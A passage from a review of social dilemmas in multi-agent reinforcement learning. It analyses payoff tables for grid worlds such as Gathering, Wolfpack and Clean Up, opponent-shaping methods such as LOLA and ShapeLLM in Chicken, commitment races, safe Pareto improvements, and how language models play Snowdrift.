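A longer removal raises T and lowers S more than it changes P, because two aggressive agents each lose apples while they are out and gain them while their rival is out. Defecting therefore becomes more attractive relative to cooperating, whatever the other agent does. This makes Gathering closer to a variant that Maynard Smith and Price described, in which retreating unhurt was as bad as a serious injury and Hawk became the best strategy.

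A designer could make Gathering more like Hawk-Dove by changing the rule for removing agents. Suppose two agents that fired at each other were both removed, while a peaceful agent that was fired at left only for a moment. A longer removal after mutual fire would then lower P and leave S almost unchanged, so agents should become less aggressive as that removal time rises.

### Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves that chase a third player, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance, called the capture radius, receives a reward. The reward is larger if both wolves are within that radius, which reflects the idea that two wolves can protect the carcass from scavengers better than one. Hunting together counts as cooperation and hunting alone as defection.

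The wolves hunted together more often when the reward for a joint capture was larger or the capture radius was wider. They found two ways of doing it. In one, they met first and then went after the prey together. In the other, whichever wolf found the prey waited beside it until its partner arrived.

The payoff tables for Wolfpack included Chicken, Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, depending on the rewards and the radius. Leibo and colleagues don't explain how the Chicken tables arose, but they could easily have done so in the following way. A wolf that follows a lone hunter will sometimes be near enough at the kill to earn the joint reward, while two wolves that hunt separately seldom will, which puts S above P. The lone hunter also saves the time it would have spent waiting, which could put T above R. The paper's introduction describes both worlds as Prisoner's Dilemmas, which is true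 of only some versions of Wolfpack. A researcher who wants to study Chicken in such a world has to measure the payoffs of the exact version they use.

### Same table, different behaviour

Leibo and colleagues also kept the worlds the same and changed the learners.

| Change to the learner | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger neural network | more defection | less defection |
| More weight on future rewards | more defection | more defection |
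| More stored experience to learn from | less defection | less defection |

"Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas" explains the effect of network size by how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, picking apples peacefully hardly depends on what the other agent is doing, but hitting a moving rival takes skill. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is simple, but hunting together requires each wolf to keep track of its partner. A larger network therefore makes it easier to learn to defect in Gathering and to cooperate in Wolfpack. Both worlds can produce a Prisoner's Dilemma table, but this difference can't be predicted from the table because it records only what each policy earns once an agent has learned it, not how hard the policy is to learn.

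In Gathering, agents that cared more about the future defected more, even though caring about the future is a reason to cooperate with a tit-for-tat player. This is because a defecting agent gives up time to aim and collects the extra apples later. With the default discount factor, an apple picked 50 steps from now counts for about 61% of an apple picked now, and a less patient agent would discount it more heavily. When apples grew back very quickly, even the patient agents didn't learn to attack.

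More stored experience reduced defection in both worlds, but for different reasons. In Gathering, it improved agents' dodging more than their aim, while in Wolfpack it gave them more opportunity to learn to hunt together.

### A snowdrift on a grid

Two 2024 papers turn the Snowdrift story into grid worlds with nearly identical rules: *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning*, by Huang, Liu and colleagues, and *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, by Kong, Huang and colleagues. Four agents move around an eight-by-eight grid with six snowdrifts. An agent standing on a drift can remove it. Every agent then gets 6 points, including the remover, who also loses 4. In the version by Huang, Liu and colleagues, agents that remove a drift together split the 4-point loss. An episode lasts at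 most 50 steps, and removed drifts don't come back.

For two agents and one drift, the rules give this table:

| One drift, two agents | Other removes it | Other leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it | 4 | 2 |
| Leave it | 6 | 0 |

The payoffs are ordered T > R > S > P and match those of the standard Snowdrift game with b = 6 and c = 4. As in that game, 2R equals T + S, so the table fails the condition that 2R be greater. Kong and colleagues avoid this problem by using a later definition for larger groups, which drops the condition.

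With four agents, the payoffs over a whole episode depend on how many of them shovel. The next table gives these payoffs, assuming that the shovellers divide the work equally and that one agent alone can clear all six drifts in time.

| Other agents that shovel | Payoff for shovelling | Payoff for not shovelling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 1 | 24 | 36 |
| 2 | 28 | 36 |
| 3 | 30 | 36 |

An agent should shovel only if nobody else will. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the rewards of cooperating and defecting agents in the grid world. If the four agents had to decide once, without seeing one another, each would shovel with a probability of 22%, according to the equation for group Snowdrift. Nobody would shovel in 37% of episodes, and each agent would average about 19 points.

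The grid world gives agents better options, because they can watch where the others are going and wait a few steps without losing the drift. The drifts lie in random places, so one agent is often closer to a drift than the rest. This could settle who clears it, just as ownership settles a contest between animals.

Clearing all six drifts earns the group 120 points, because each drift adds 24 points and clearing it subtracts 4. The total is the same whether four agents earn 30 each or one agent does all the work and earns 12 while the other three earn 36 each. A group score close to the maximum is therefore evidence that agents cleared the snow, but not that they shared the work.

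### How agents did in the snow

Huang and colleagues first trained groups in which all four agents used the same method. Their own method, HOP, estimates what each other agent is trying to do and plans a response. HOP agents came close to the maximum average of 30 points each. Prosocial agents, which learned from the group's shared reward, came second. They had no reason to leave the work to others, but they still had trouble settling who would clear the last drift. The five other methods, including an ordinary self-interested learner called A3C, did worse.

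The next experiment placed one agent among three unfamiliar partners for 2,400 steps, or at least 48 episodes. The scores below come from the last 600 steps. A score of 0 is the lowest result of any method tested with those partners, and 1 is the result of an agent that had trained with them at length.

| Agent | With three that always shovel | With three that never shovel |
|---|---|---|
| HOP | 0.48 | 0.55 |
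| HOP without goal inference | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Self-interested A3C | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Prosocial A3C | 0.00 | 0.38 |

When its partners always shovel, an agent earns most by doing nothing. Prosocial agents scored lowest with these partners, probably because they kept shovelling. When its partners never shovel, an agent has to clear the drifts itself. The self-interested learner largely failed to do this, although it would have profited. HOP adapted best to partners that never shovel, but it reached only about half of the reference score with either type of partner.

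Kong and colleagues tested LASE, a method in which an agent gives part of its reward to others based on how much their actions seem to have helped it. LASE groups nearly reached the maximum of 120 points. Agents trained directly on the group's total did slightly better, but that method requires access to everyone's rewards. The ordinary self-interested learner did not beat LASE, although the researchers consider this world one of their milder dilemmas.

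The LASE paper also calculates that, in a repeated two-player game with a plain payoff table, LASE would cooperate more than half the time in Snowdrift. This is less impressive than it sounds, because ordinary players at the mixed equilibrium already cooperate more than half the time whenever the cost-to-benefit ratio r is below 1/2.

### Is Clean Up a snowdrift?

In Clean Up, agents earn 1 point for each apple they pick, but apples grow only if somebody keeps a nearby river clean. Waste builds up steadily, and apples grow more and more slowly until they stop growing. Each episode starts with the river so dirty that there are no apples.

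The usual comparison is with a public goods game, a group version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which players pay into a common pot that the organiser multiplies and divides equally. If four players have 10 points each and the organiser doubles the pot, a player who pays in 10 gets 5 of those points back, whatever the others do. Each player is therefore always better off keeping the points, although all four would end up with 20 if everyone paid in.

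Clean Up differs from the public goods game when nobody else contributes. A player who contributes alone in the public goods game loses 5 points, but an agent that cleans the river alone gives up nothing, since there are no apples to pick. Kong and colleagues tested a version with four agents and concluded that it involves greed but not fear, like their snowdrift world.

It is less certain that a lone cleaner gains anything. In the LASE run described in detail, one agent did all the cleaning and picked no apples, so it got no reward from the environment. It would have earned about the same if nobody had cleaned, so S is roughly equal to P and the game is on the border between Snowdrift and the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the apples grew close enough to the river for a cleaner to pick some before the others took them all, S would be higher than P and the game would be a kind of Snowdrift.

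Clean Up is closer to Snowdrift when the river is dirty and nobody is cleaning it, and closer to a public goods game when some agents are already at work. In the snowdrift world, a second shoveller adds nothing to the group's total, because the group clears the same six drifts with the same total effort. In Clean Up, waste keeps arriving and apples grow faster the cleaner the river is, so a second cleaner can increase the harvest. The extra apples go to whoever picks them, and the cleaner has less time for picking.

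Cleaning is also harder to learn than removing snowdrifts. An agent gains 2 points as soon as it removes a snowdrift, but it gets nothing when it cleans the river and may never pick the apples that grow as a result. Groups of four self-interested learners earned almost nothing in Clean Up. Kong and colleagues may have made cleaning harder to learn by removing the beam that lets agents clean from a distance in the original game. They also removed the beam for attacking other agents, so their results may not hold for the original.

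LASE agents handled the division of labour by giving rewards to the cleaner. They scored 0.80 on a fairness measure that equals 1 when everyone earns the same. Agents trained on the group's total reward scored 0.50 because two of the four earned almost nothing. But a group in which three agents earn equal amounts and the fourth earns nothing would score 0.75, so the gifts may have reduced inequality only a little. The detailed results also come from a single training run.

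Another test shows why the group's total reward isn't enough to judge an agent. A single LASE agent among three self-interested learners led one of the learners to take up cleaning, while the LASE agent and the other two picked apples. When an agent trained on the group's total reward took its place, that agent did all the cleaning and earned nothing, though the two groups had similar total rewards.

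### When learners don't follow the table

Agents can behave unexpectedly even in a world with the intended payoffs. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) studied this using Stag Hunt, which has fear but no greed. Two agents moved on a five-by-five grid with one stag and two plants. An agent earned 25 points if both reached the stag together, 2 for reaching a plant and −1 for reaching the stag alone. The researchers made eight versions by varying whether the agents started in fixed or random places, whether the stag did, and whether the stag walked towards the nearest agent or moved at random.

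In five versions, the agents learned to hunt together much of the time. In the other three, where the stag moved at random, they nearly always settled for plants. Longer training and different learning settings didn't help.

The agents were capable of doing better. When plants were worth nothing for the first half of training, agents in all three versions learned to hunt, and they kept hunting much of the time after plants regained their value. Yasir and colleagues then estimated payoff tables using these hunters as cooperators and the plant-eaters as defectors. All three tables were still Stag Hunts. In the version with the most randomness, for example, R was about 8.4, T and P were just under 2, and S was 0.4.

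Yasir and colleagues describe foraging as the "risk-dominant" choice, meaning the safer one when a player is unsure what the other will do. By the usual definition, the risk-dominant action is the better choice when the other player is equally likely to do either, and here that action is hunting. In the measured tables, hunting has the higher average payoff even if the other agent hunts with a probability of only 10% to 19%. The agents' failure to hunt is therefore more surprising than the paper suggests. A likely explanation is that two untrained agents seldom reach a randomly moving stag at the same time, so they rarely experience the large reward.

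More randomness did not always make things worse. Agents failed when only the stag's movement was random but succeeded when its starting place was random too. Researchers haven't run the same experiment in a snowdrift world, where agents would also have an incentive to leave the work to others.

### Unequal players

All the tables so far give both players the same payoffs, but agents in a simulated world can differ in what they earn or in what they can do. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) call a sequential social dilemma asymmetric if R, S, T or P differs between any two players. They built asymmetric versions of two existing games, Harvest and Coins. In Harvest, ten agents pick apples that grow back only if enough other apples remain nearby, and the agents can also knock one another out for 25 steps. In Coins, two agents collect coins of two colours, and each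 agent loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour.

In one version of Harvest, half the agents earned 0.5 per apple and the other half 1.5. The researchers trained agents with two methods that penalize unequal rewards, treating a gap in rewards as a sign that somebody is defecting. But in this version, two agents that each pick ten apples earn 5 and 15 points even though neither has defected.

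With inequity aversion, the agents on low rewards stopped moving, and the others picked the remaining apples. With the other method, the agents on low rewards aimed their attacks at those on higher rewards, because knocking them out narrowed the gap in rewards, so a penalty meant to encourage cooperation gave the low-reward agents a reason to defect.

Demir and colleagues propose comparing each agent's recent reward with its own lowest and highest levels so far in the episode. They also let agents with more influence have a stronger social motive, and let agents pass on estimates of how others are doing, so no agent needs to see everyone's rewards. With these changes, agents with low rewards no longer singled out those with higher rewards, and cooperation emerged faster in both games. One weakness is that an agent that others have exploited from the start has never earned much, so even a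 poor reward can look good by comparison.

In Snowdrift, inequality can change which game each player is in. Suppose that a cleared road is worth 4 to each driver, but clearing it alone would subtract 5 from one driver's payoff and 1 from the other's. The first driver would get −1 by shovelling alone and 0 by staying stuck, so that driver has Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs and never shovels. The second would get 3 by shovelling alone and still has Snowdrift payoffs. Because of this inequality, the only equilibrium is for the second driver to do all the work.

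A penalty for unequal rewards could do harm in Snowdrift even between equal drivers. With b = 4 and c = 3, a driver who shovels alone gets 1 and the other gets 4. If each driver also loses half a point for every point by which the other is ahead, shovelling alone is worth −0.5, which is worse than the 0 from staying stuck. The original game had only greed, the temptation to let the other driver do the shovelling. The penalty adds fear of being the only one to shovel, which turns the game into a Prisoner's Dilemma.

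## What happens when agents try to predict or steer one another?

When two independent learners play Chicken, chance largely determines which of them ends up swerving. An agent that takes its partner's learning into account can try to influence the outcome by going straight often enough that the partner learns to swerve. The agent then gets the highest payoff in every round. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines shaping as acting to manipulate how the other players learn, and therefore how they later behave. Two agents that try to shape each other can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Chicken they can learn to crash.

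### How a shaping agent learns

Suppose agent A swerves with probability x and agent B with probability y. With the Chicken payoffs T = 4, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, their average payoffs are

V_A = x + 4y − 2xy and V_B = y + 4x − 2xy.

An independent learner treats the other agent's probability of swerving as fixed and adjusts its own in whichever direction raises its payoff. A's gradient, the rate at which its payoff changes as x increases, is 1 − 2y. A therefore learns to swerve more often if B swerves less than half the time, and to go straight more often if B swerves more than half the time.

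Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method known as LOLA, which looks one step further. It changes x to raise the payoff that A will get after B's next update:

1. A predicts B's next update, assuming that B is an independent learner. B's gradient is 1 − 2x, so B will change y by η(1 − 2x), where η is the learning rate that A attributes to B.
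2. A works out how its own policy affects that update. Each small increase in x lowers B's change by 2η times as much.
3. A multiplies this effect by what it gains when B swerves more, which is 4 − 2x.
4. A adds the result to its ordinary gradient.

If A's own learning rate is δ, the update is

change in x = δ[(1 − 2y) − 2η(4 − 2x)].

Policies usually have many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Foerster and colleagues' general rule for agent 1 is

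change in θ₁ = δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂,

where θ₁ stands for agent 1's parameters, V₁ and V₂ for the two agents' expected total rewards, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ for gradients with respect to each agent's parameters. The first term is the independent learner's update. The second multiplies the benefit to agent 1 of a change in agent 2's policy by agent 1's influence on that change. To calculate it, agent 1 needs to know the other's rewards and its policy, or estimate the policy from behaviour.

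In Chicken, the second term is negative for every x, so it always pushes A towards going straight. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the second term is zero because B's payoff is 1 − y + 3x. B gains by defecting more whatever A does, so A can't change the direction in which B learns.

A shaping agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore needs a policy that responds to what the other agent does. Foerster and colleagues used the repeated game and let agents remember the previous round. Each agent scored −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 training runs, pairs of independent learners averaged −1.98 and pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, mostly by learning tit-for-tat. When a LOLA agent played an independent learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the independent learner −1.54, so an agent did better by switching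 to LOLA whichever method the other used.

### Two agents that both expect the other to yield

Suppose that two LOLA agents playing Chicken always go straight, so their probabilities of swerving, x and y, are 0. An independent learner would begin to swerve, because its gradient is 1. A LOLA agent's update is δ(1 − 8η), which is negative when η is greater than 1/8. Each agent then keeps going straight, because the expected gain from teaching the other to swerve outweighs the immediate gain from swerving itself. At η = 1/4, both agents swerve less and less from almost any starting point until they crash every time.

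Each agent wrongly assumes that its partner is an independent learner. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) call this behaviour "arrogant" in *COLA*, because a LOLA agent assumes that it can shape its opponent without having to adapt to being shaped itself. One remedy is to assume that the opponent is also a LOLA agent, but that opponent would then be making the same false assumption about the first agent. Adding more levels of reasoning doesn't always lead to a stable answer.

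Willi and colleagues instead trained a pair of update rules, each of which correctly predicts the other. Their method converged for a wider range of learning rates than LOLA. But they proved that such rules can still fail to preserve stable outcomes of the original game, which contradicted an earlier suggestion that LOLA's false assumption caused this failure.

### Agents that can read each other's policies

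Two agents could also base their choices on predictions of what the other will do. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2021) combined this idea with opponent shaping and compared the Prisoner's Dilemma with Chicken.

Each of Hutter's agents has a policy made up of four probabilities. With probability s, it predicts the other's action and responds to it. Otherwise it ignores the other and cooperates with probability u. If it predicts cooperation, it cooperates with probability m, and if it predicts defection, with probability n. When the other agent cooperates with probability b, the first agent's overall probability of cooperating is

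a = (1 − s)u + s[mb + n(1 − b)].

The same equation with the roles reversed gives b.

If both agents always made predictions, A would have to predict B's prediction of A's prediction of B, and so on forever. Hutter therefore required each agent to ignore the other at least once in every 1,000 decisions on average. The chain of predictions then always ends, and the two equations can be solved exactly.

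Suppose two agents each match the action they predict the other will take, and cooperate when they make no prediction. Let a and b be their probabilities of cooperating. If both always make a prediction, the only requirement is that a = b, which holds for mutual cooperation, mutual defection and any equal probabilities in between. If each makes no prediction 0.1% of the time, then a = 0.001 + 0.999b and b = 0.001 + 0.999a, and the only solution is that both always cooperate. Against an agent that always defects, the same policy cooperates only 0.1% of the time. It can therefore support cooperation in a single round, with no past behaviour to reward or punish.

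Hutter used these payoffs:

| Game | T | R | S | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 40 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Chicken | 40 | 30 | 0 | −30 |

Hutter tested independent learners, LOLA and a related method, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), which weakens the shaping term when it conflicts with the rest of the agent's policy update. The agents started with nearly random policies and updated them 1,000 times, once after each single-round game. Their own learning rate, δ, was always 1, while η, the learning rate each agent assumed for its opponent, ranged from 0.1 to 100. An agent with a high η acts as if its opponent will change a lot in response to it.

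### Cooperation in one game, a contest in the other

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, independent learners always ended up defecting, although they could have learned the matching policy. Two LOLA agents with η = 3 cooperated almost every time and averaged 29.8 of the 30 points available from mutual cooperation. Their policies resembled the matching policy but were somewhat more forgiving.

Even when Hutter started independent learners close to the matching policy, their cooperation began to decline after a few hundred updates. Against a partner that almost always matches, an agent does slightly better by cooperating unconditionally, because this avoids triggering retaliation. But as agents stop responding to predictions, they stop giving each other a reason to cooperate. The shaping term prevented the decline by accounting for the partner's future incentive to exploit an unconditional cooperator.

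In Chicken, one independent learner always went straight and the other always swerved, so a pair averaged 20 points per agent. With LOLA, the result depended heavily on η. The table gives each row agent's average payoff against each column agent. Hutter's error margins are as large as 4 points.

| LOLA agent in Chicken | Opponent's η = 1 | η = 3 | η = 10 | η = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
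| η = 3 | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| η = 10 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| η = 30 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 19.7 |

An agent with η = 3 did best, or nearly best, against every opponent. It exploited agents that looked less far ahead and those that looked much further ahead, so someone choosing a LOLA agent to play for them would have good reason to choose η = 3. If both sides did so, they would average about 21 points, hardly more than two independent learners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same choice by both sides produced nearly full cooperation.

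An SOS agent with η = 3 beat one with η = 1 by learning to go straight without making any prediction. Hutter compares this to throwing the steering wheel out of the window. The strategy worked because the other agent still responded to what its opponent did.

The figures above are for an exact version of LOLA, which calculates the payoffs after the opponent's predicted update. At some middle values of η, two exact LOLA agents swerved together more often than they reached any other outcome. The original method uses a linear approximation of those payoffs, as in the formula given earlier. The worst results came with this approximation and a large η, when both LOLA and SOS agents learned to go straight and crash, for a payoff of −30 each.

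One likely reason is that a linear estimate is unbounded, so with a large η it can overstate an agent's influence, implying more swerving than is possible. SOS failed even though it was designed to avoid arrogant behaviour. Its safeguard compares the shaping term with a gradient that already accounts for the opponent's next update. If both agents are going straight, that gradient may include a predicted swerve by the opponent and so, like the shaping term, may favour going straight.

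### Why the same method has opposite effects

An agent that threatens to answer defection with defection does best to carry out the threat in Hutter's Prisoner's Dilemma, but not in Chicken. Against a defector, it gets 10 by defecting and 0 by cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but −30 by defecting and 0 by giving way in Chicken. An agent that always matched its opponent's action could still deter defection in Chicken. But against a determined opponent, the agent earns more by giving way, and the opponent gains by making it do so.

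Shaping also has a different target in each game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can't get its opponent to cooperate for long by promising to defect, so the useful way to influence it is to reward cooperation. In Chicken, an agent gets its opponent to cooperate, or swerve, by going straight. Each agent prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves, so both try to reach their preferred equilibrium by going straight.

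This contrast depends partly on playing a single round. When Hutter had agents play Chicken repeatedly and remember the previous round, mutual swerving was more common over a wide range of η. Agents in the repeated game receive a payoff in every round, while Hutter's predicting agents receive one only after all their predictions have ended. Agents that remember what both players did can also use strategies such as Pavlov, which depend on an agent's own last action. Access to another agent's policy therefore does not fully substitute for playing against it repeatedly.

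### Shaping over many updates

LOLA looks only one update ahead. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, which learns from the whole course of an opponent's training by treating it as a larger game. In each turn of that game, M-FOS chooses a policy, the agents play, and the opponent updates its own policy. After 100 turns in the experiments on simple payoff tables, M-FOS uses the opponent's responses to adjust how it chooses policies, aiming to increase its total reward. It doesn't need information about how the opponent learns.

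In this version of Chicken, both agents scored 0 if they both swerved and −100 if they crashed. If only one swerved, it scored −1 and the other scored +1. M-FOS did well, although it scored lower against LOLA. This may be because LOLA keeps pressing its opponent to swerve, and an opponent that learns from long-run rewards has a strong reason to avoid a crash. Two LOLA agents did far worse together, averaging −85.96. Since the two agents' scores add up to zero in every outcome except a crash, this average is equivalent to crashing about 86% of the time.

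M-FOS agents can also train against each other, but the result then depends on where they start, as it does for independent learners. Lu and colleagues therefore paired M-FOS with independent learners first and gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. This gives both agents a common starting point, which matters in a game with two conflicting equilibria.

### Shaping between language models

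Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted this approach to language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. Their method, ShapeLLM, gives the shaping agent the last round's actions and a running count of past outcomes as text. The agents were copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, and chose an action by producing a single word or letter. They were trained further on the game itself with reinforcement learning, rather than only reading its rules.

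Each episode lasted 20 rounds. The ordinary learner updated after every episode, while the shaper updated only after five episodes, so it could learn how its behaviour had changed its partner. The Chicken payoffs were T = 3, R = 2, S = 1 and P = −5.

| Pair after training | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Shaper and ordinary learner | 2.98 | 1.01 | 3.99 |

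In each of the ten training runs, one learner went straight and the other swerved. Each position won equally often, so both averaged 2.00, which is also what mutual swerving would give. When one agent was a shaper, it won every time. It sharply reduced its swerving early in training, and its partner learned to give way. Shaping determined which agent benefited but left their total payoff almost unchanged.

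The shaper also won against partners that initially swerved about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, averaging between 2.95 and 3.00. To test whether extra information alone could explain the shaper's success, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two ordinary learners a count of outcomes within the current episode. That learner averaged 2.60 with one set of action labels for its partner but only 1.00 with another, so the information wasn't a reliable advantage.

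A simpler explanation for part of the shaper's success is that it changed more slowly than its partner. It updated a fifth as often and, in the main Chicken experiment, used a tenth of the learning rate. With these payoffs, swerving is the better response to any opponent that goes straight more than one time in seven. A fast learner can learn to swerve before a slow one has changed much, and the slow one can then learn to go straight. The comparison with extra information doesn't rule this out, because both of its learners used the same learning rate.

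These experiments paired a shaper with an ordinary learner, so they don't test what happens when two language models each try to make the other yield. Shaping helped both agents in Stag Hunt, where their average payoffs rose from 1.30 to 3.96, because both preferred the same equilibrium, whereas Chicken has no pure equilibrium that both agents like best.

### Agreements that agents learn to make

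Agents might avoid this contest if they could make binding agreements. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, trained agents to do so. Each agent first proposes an action for itself. All agents then see the proposals and decide whether to commit to the combined plan. If everyone commits, the environment carries out the plan; otherwise, each agent chooses its action independently.

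An agent learns what to propose, when to commit and what to do without an agreement. It also considers how its proposals affect the others' willingness to commit. In one version, training penalises proposals that would leave any agent worse off than acting independently would.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose mutual cooperation and commit to it, and to defect if there was no agreement. Committing is safe in this game because the agreement takes effect only if both agents accept it. Independent learners continued to defect. Zhu and colleagues found that agents also learned to cooperate in a grid game, where each agent gains by advancing but the other loses twice as much, and in a public goods game with up to ten players.

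The closest test to Chicken was a repeated game with T = 2, R = P = 0 and S = −1. No outcome of a single round gave both agents more than 0, but if they took turns getting 2 and −1, each would average 0.5. When Zhu and colleagues let agents commit to plans lasting several rounds, the agents learned to take turns. This result is relevant to versions of Chicken such as Melting Pot's, where taking turns gives a higher average payoff than always cooperating. But in each round of this game, defecting was better whatever the other agent did, so the agents did not face Chicken's conflict over which equilibrium to settle on.

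None of these test games is Chicken, where the method's effect probably depends on what the agents would do if negotiations failed. Suppose T = 4, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0. If both agents would otherwise play the mixed equilibrium and average 2 points, both gain by committing to swerve. If one has already learned to go straight and the other to swerve, the first gets 4 without an agreement and has no reason to accept 3. An agent can therefore gain by becoming stubborn before it negotiates, so the agents may still compete over who swerves, but at an earlier stage.

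The method also assumes that the environment enforces every agreement. Without that enforcement, two agents would still need a way to make their commitments believable.

### A race to commit first

If agents can make their own commitments, they must also choose when to make them. In his 2019 post *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that this could push agents into committing too early. As with the removable steering wheels, an agent gains from committing only if the other hasn't committed. Each therefore has a reason to commit before thinking carefully or finding out what the other has done, and if both commit, they crash.

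Predicting another agent's decision can be a disadvantage, even when the prediction uses no resources. In Hutter's version of Chicken, an agent that predicts its opponent and chooses the best response gets 0 against one that always goes straight, while the opponent gets 40. The opponent doesn't have to move first to gain this advantage, because it goes straight regardless of what the predictor does, and the predictor responds to that. Two agents that always go straight get −30 each.

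The argument assumes that agents can make commitments they can't easily reverse, that other agents can see or correctly predict those commitments, and that the other agents will respond by giving way. The incentive to commit weakens if agents refuse to yield to anyone who commits in order to exploit them. But that refusal is itself a commitment, and it leads to a crash whenever it fails to deter the other agent.

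An agent could instead make a conditional commitment, such as "I will swerve if you make the same commitment, and otherwise I will go straight". Two agents with this policy would both swerve, but they need to recognise each other's policies as compatible and agree on what counts as a fair outcome. Agreeing on fairness is harder when the agents want different things or when a crash would harm one more than the other.

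### Making a failed contest less harmful

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021), Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way to limit the damage without first settling who should yield. They considered people who delegate a game to representatives, such as AI agents, and can't predict how those representatives will play. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that leaves nobody worse off, and may leave people better off, regardless of how the representatives would have played the original game.

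Suppose the owners of two self-driving cars can replace an ordinary crash, worth 0 to each owner, with a milder one worth 0.5. They instruct their cars to use the milder version but to make decisions as if a crash were still worth 0. The cars then face the same choices as before and should go straight exactly as often. If one or both would have swerved, nothing changes. If they would have crashed, each owner gains 0.5. The owners can therefore expect to be no worse off, even if they don't know how likely a crash is.

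The instruction to treat the milder crash as worth 0 is essential. With it, each owner's average in the mixed equilibrium rises from 2 points to 2.13. If the cars instead used the crash's real value of 0.5, they would swerve only a third of the time at the new equilibrium, rather than half. They would crash in 44% of meetings rather than 25%, and their owners would average 1.67 points. The same effect occurs in Hawk-Dove, where, as described earlier, fights are more frequent when they are less dangerous.

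The improvement is therefore safe only if the representatives play the substitute game as they would have played the original. Both owners must also be able to instruct their representatives to do this, and each must trust that the other has done so. Otherwise, one owner might secretly let their car take advantage of crashes being less harmful. Finally, a milder outcome must be available to replace the real conflict.

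Even then, the cars crash as often as before, and each owner still gains if the other's car yields. Safe Pareto improvements reduce the harm when two agents commit to incompatible demands, but they don't remove the incentive to commit first.

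## How do language models play these games?

In the standard test, researchers give a language model only a text prompt containing the rules and payoffs, an instruction to maximise its points and a request for a move. A program usually sends the prompt many times because the same model can give different answers. Garcia Segura and colleagues instead trained their models on the games.

A prompt can ask a model for an action or for a probability. Suppose the mixed equilibrium is to swerve 60% of the time. A model that works this out and then names the likelier action will swerve every time, so an observer who sees only its actions may conclude that it never considered going straight. If the model instead answers "60% swerve, 40% straight" and a program randomly picks the action using those odds, the experimenter can see the model's strategy directly. Three hundred answers from one model are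 more like 300 decisions by one player than one decision each by 300 people.

### Snowdrift with early models

In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, Lorè and Heydari (2023) ran one of the first tests to include Snowdrift, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2. They built four games by assigning the same four payoffs to different outcomes. In the fourth, Prisoner's Delight, a player gets a higher payoff by cooperating, whatever the other player does. The last two columns give a player's average payoff against someone who chooses at random.

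| Game | T | R | S | P | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowdrift | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Stag Hunt | 5 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Prisoner's Delight | 5 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 6.5 | 3.5 |

Lorè and Heydari paired each game with each of five stories: a summit between heads of state, a meeting of two chief executives, a conference on a joint environmental commitment, a talk between colleagues competing for a promotion, and a chat between friends looking for a compromise. They ran each combination 300 times on each model and asked for a choice without an explanation.

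GPT-3.5 usually defected, even in Prisoner's Delight, and the story affected its choices more than the payoffs did. GPT-4 mostly cooperated in Stag Hunt and Prisoner's Delight and mostly defected in Snowdrift and the Prisoner's Dilemma. LLaMa-2 defected less often than GPT-4 in Snowdrift. In three of the five stories, it played each of the four games differently.

Lorè and Heydari concluded that GPT-4 sorted games into two groups without recognising what was distinctive about each game. The payoffs they used make this hard to establish. In their Snowdrift game, cooperating earns 1 point more than defecting against a defector and 5 points less against a cooperator, so a player at the mixed equilibrium defects 83% of the time. A model that understood the game perfectly could do the same, or could defect every time if it named the likelier action. GPT-4 would also produce the same two groups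 if it chose the best reply to a player who acts at random. A Snowdrift game in which cooperating takes less effort would have been a better test. With b = 4 and c = 1, for example, the equilibrium rate of cooperation is 86%, compared with 0% in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The models' explanations are better evidence of confusion. When asked for its reasons, GPT-4 tended to describe every game as a Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-3.5 listed the four Snowdrift payoffs correctly, including the 10 points for defecting on a cooperator, but then wrote that the 5 points from mutual cooperation were the most it could get. However, Lorè and Heydari collected only a few such explanations, and a model may reason differently when it has to explain its choice than when it has to answer immediately.

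In the story about friends, GPT-4 cooperated in all four games. When explaining one of these choices, it mentioned a shared aim of maintaining the friendship. The story may therefore have given the model a goal besides points, in which case cooperating was not necessarily a mistake. Of the other stories, only the environmental one led GPT-4 to cooperate noticeably more in Snowdrift than in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

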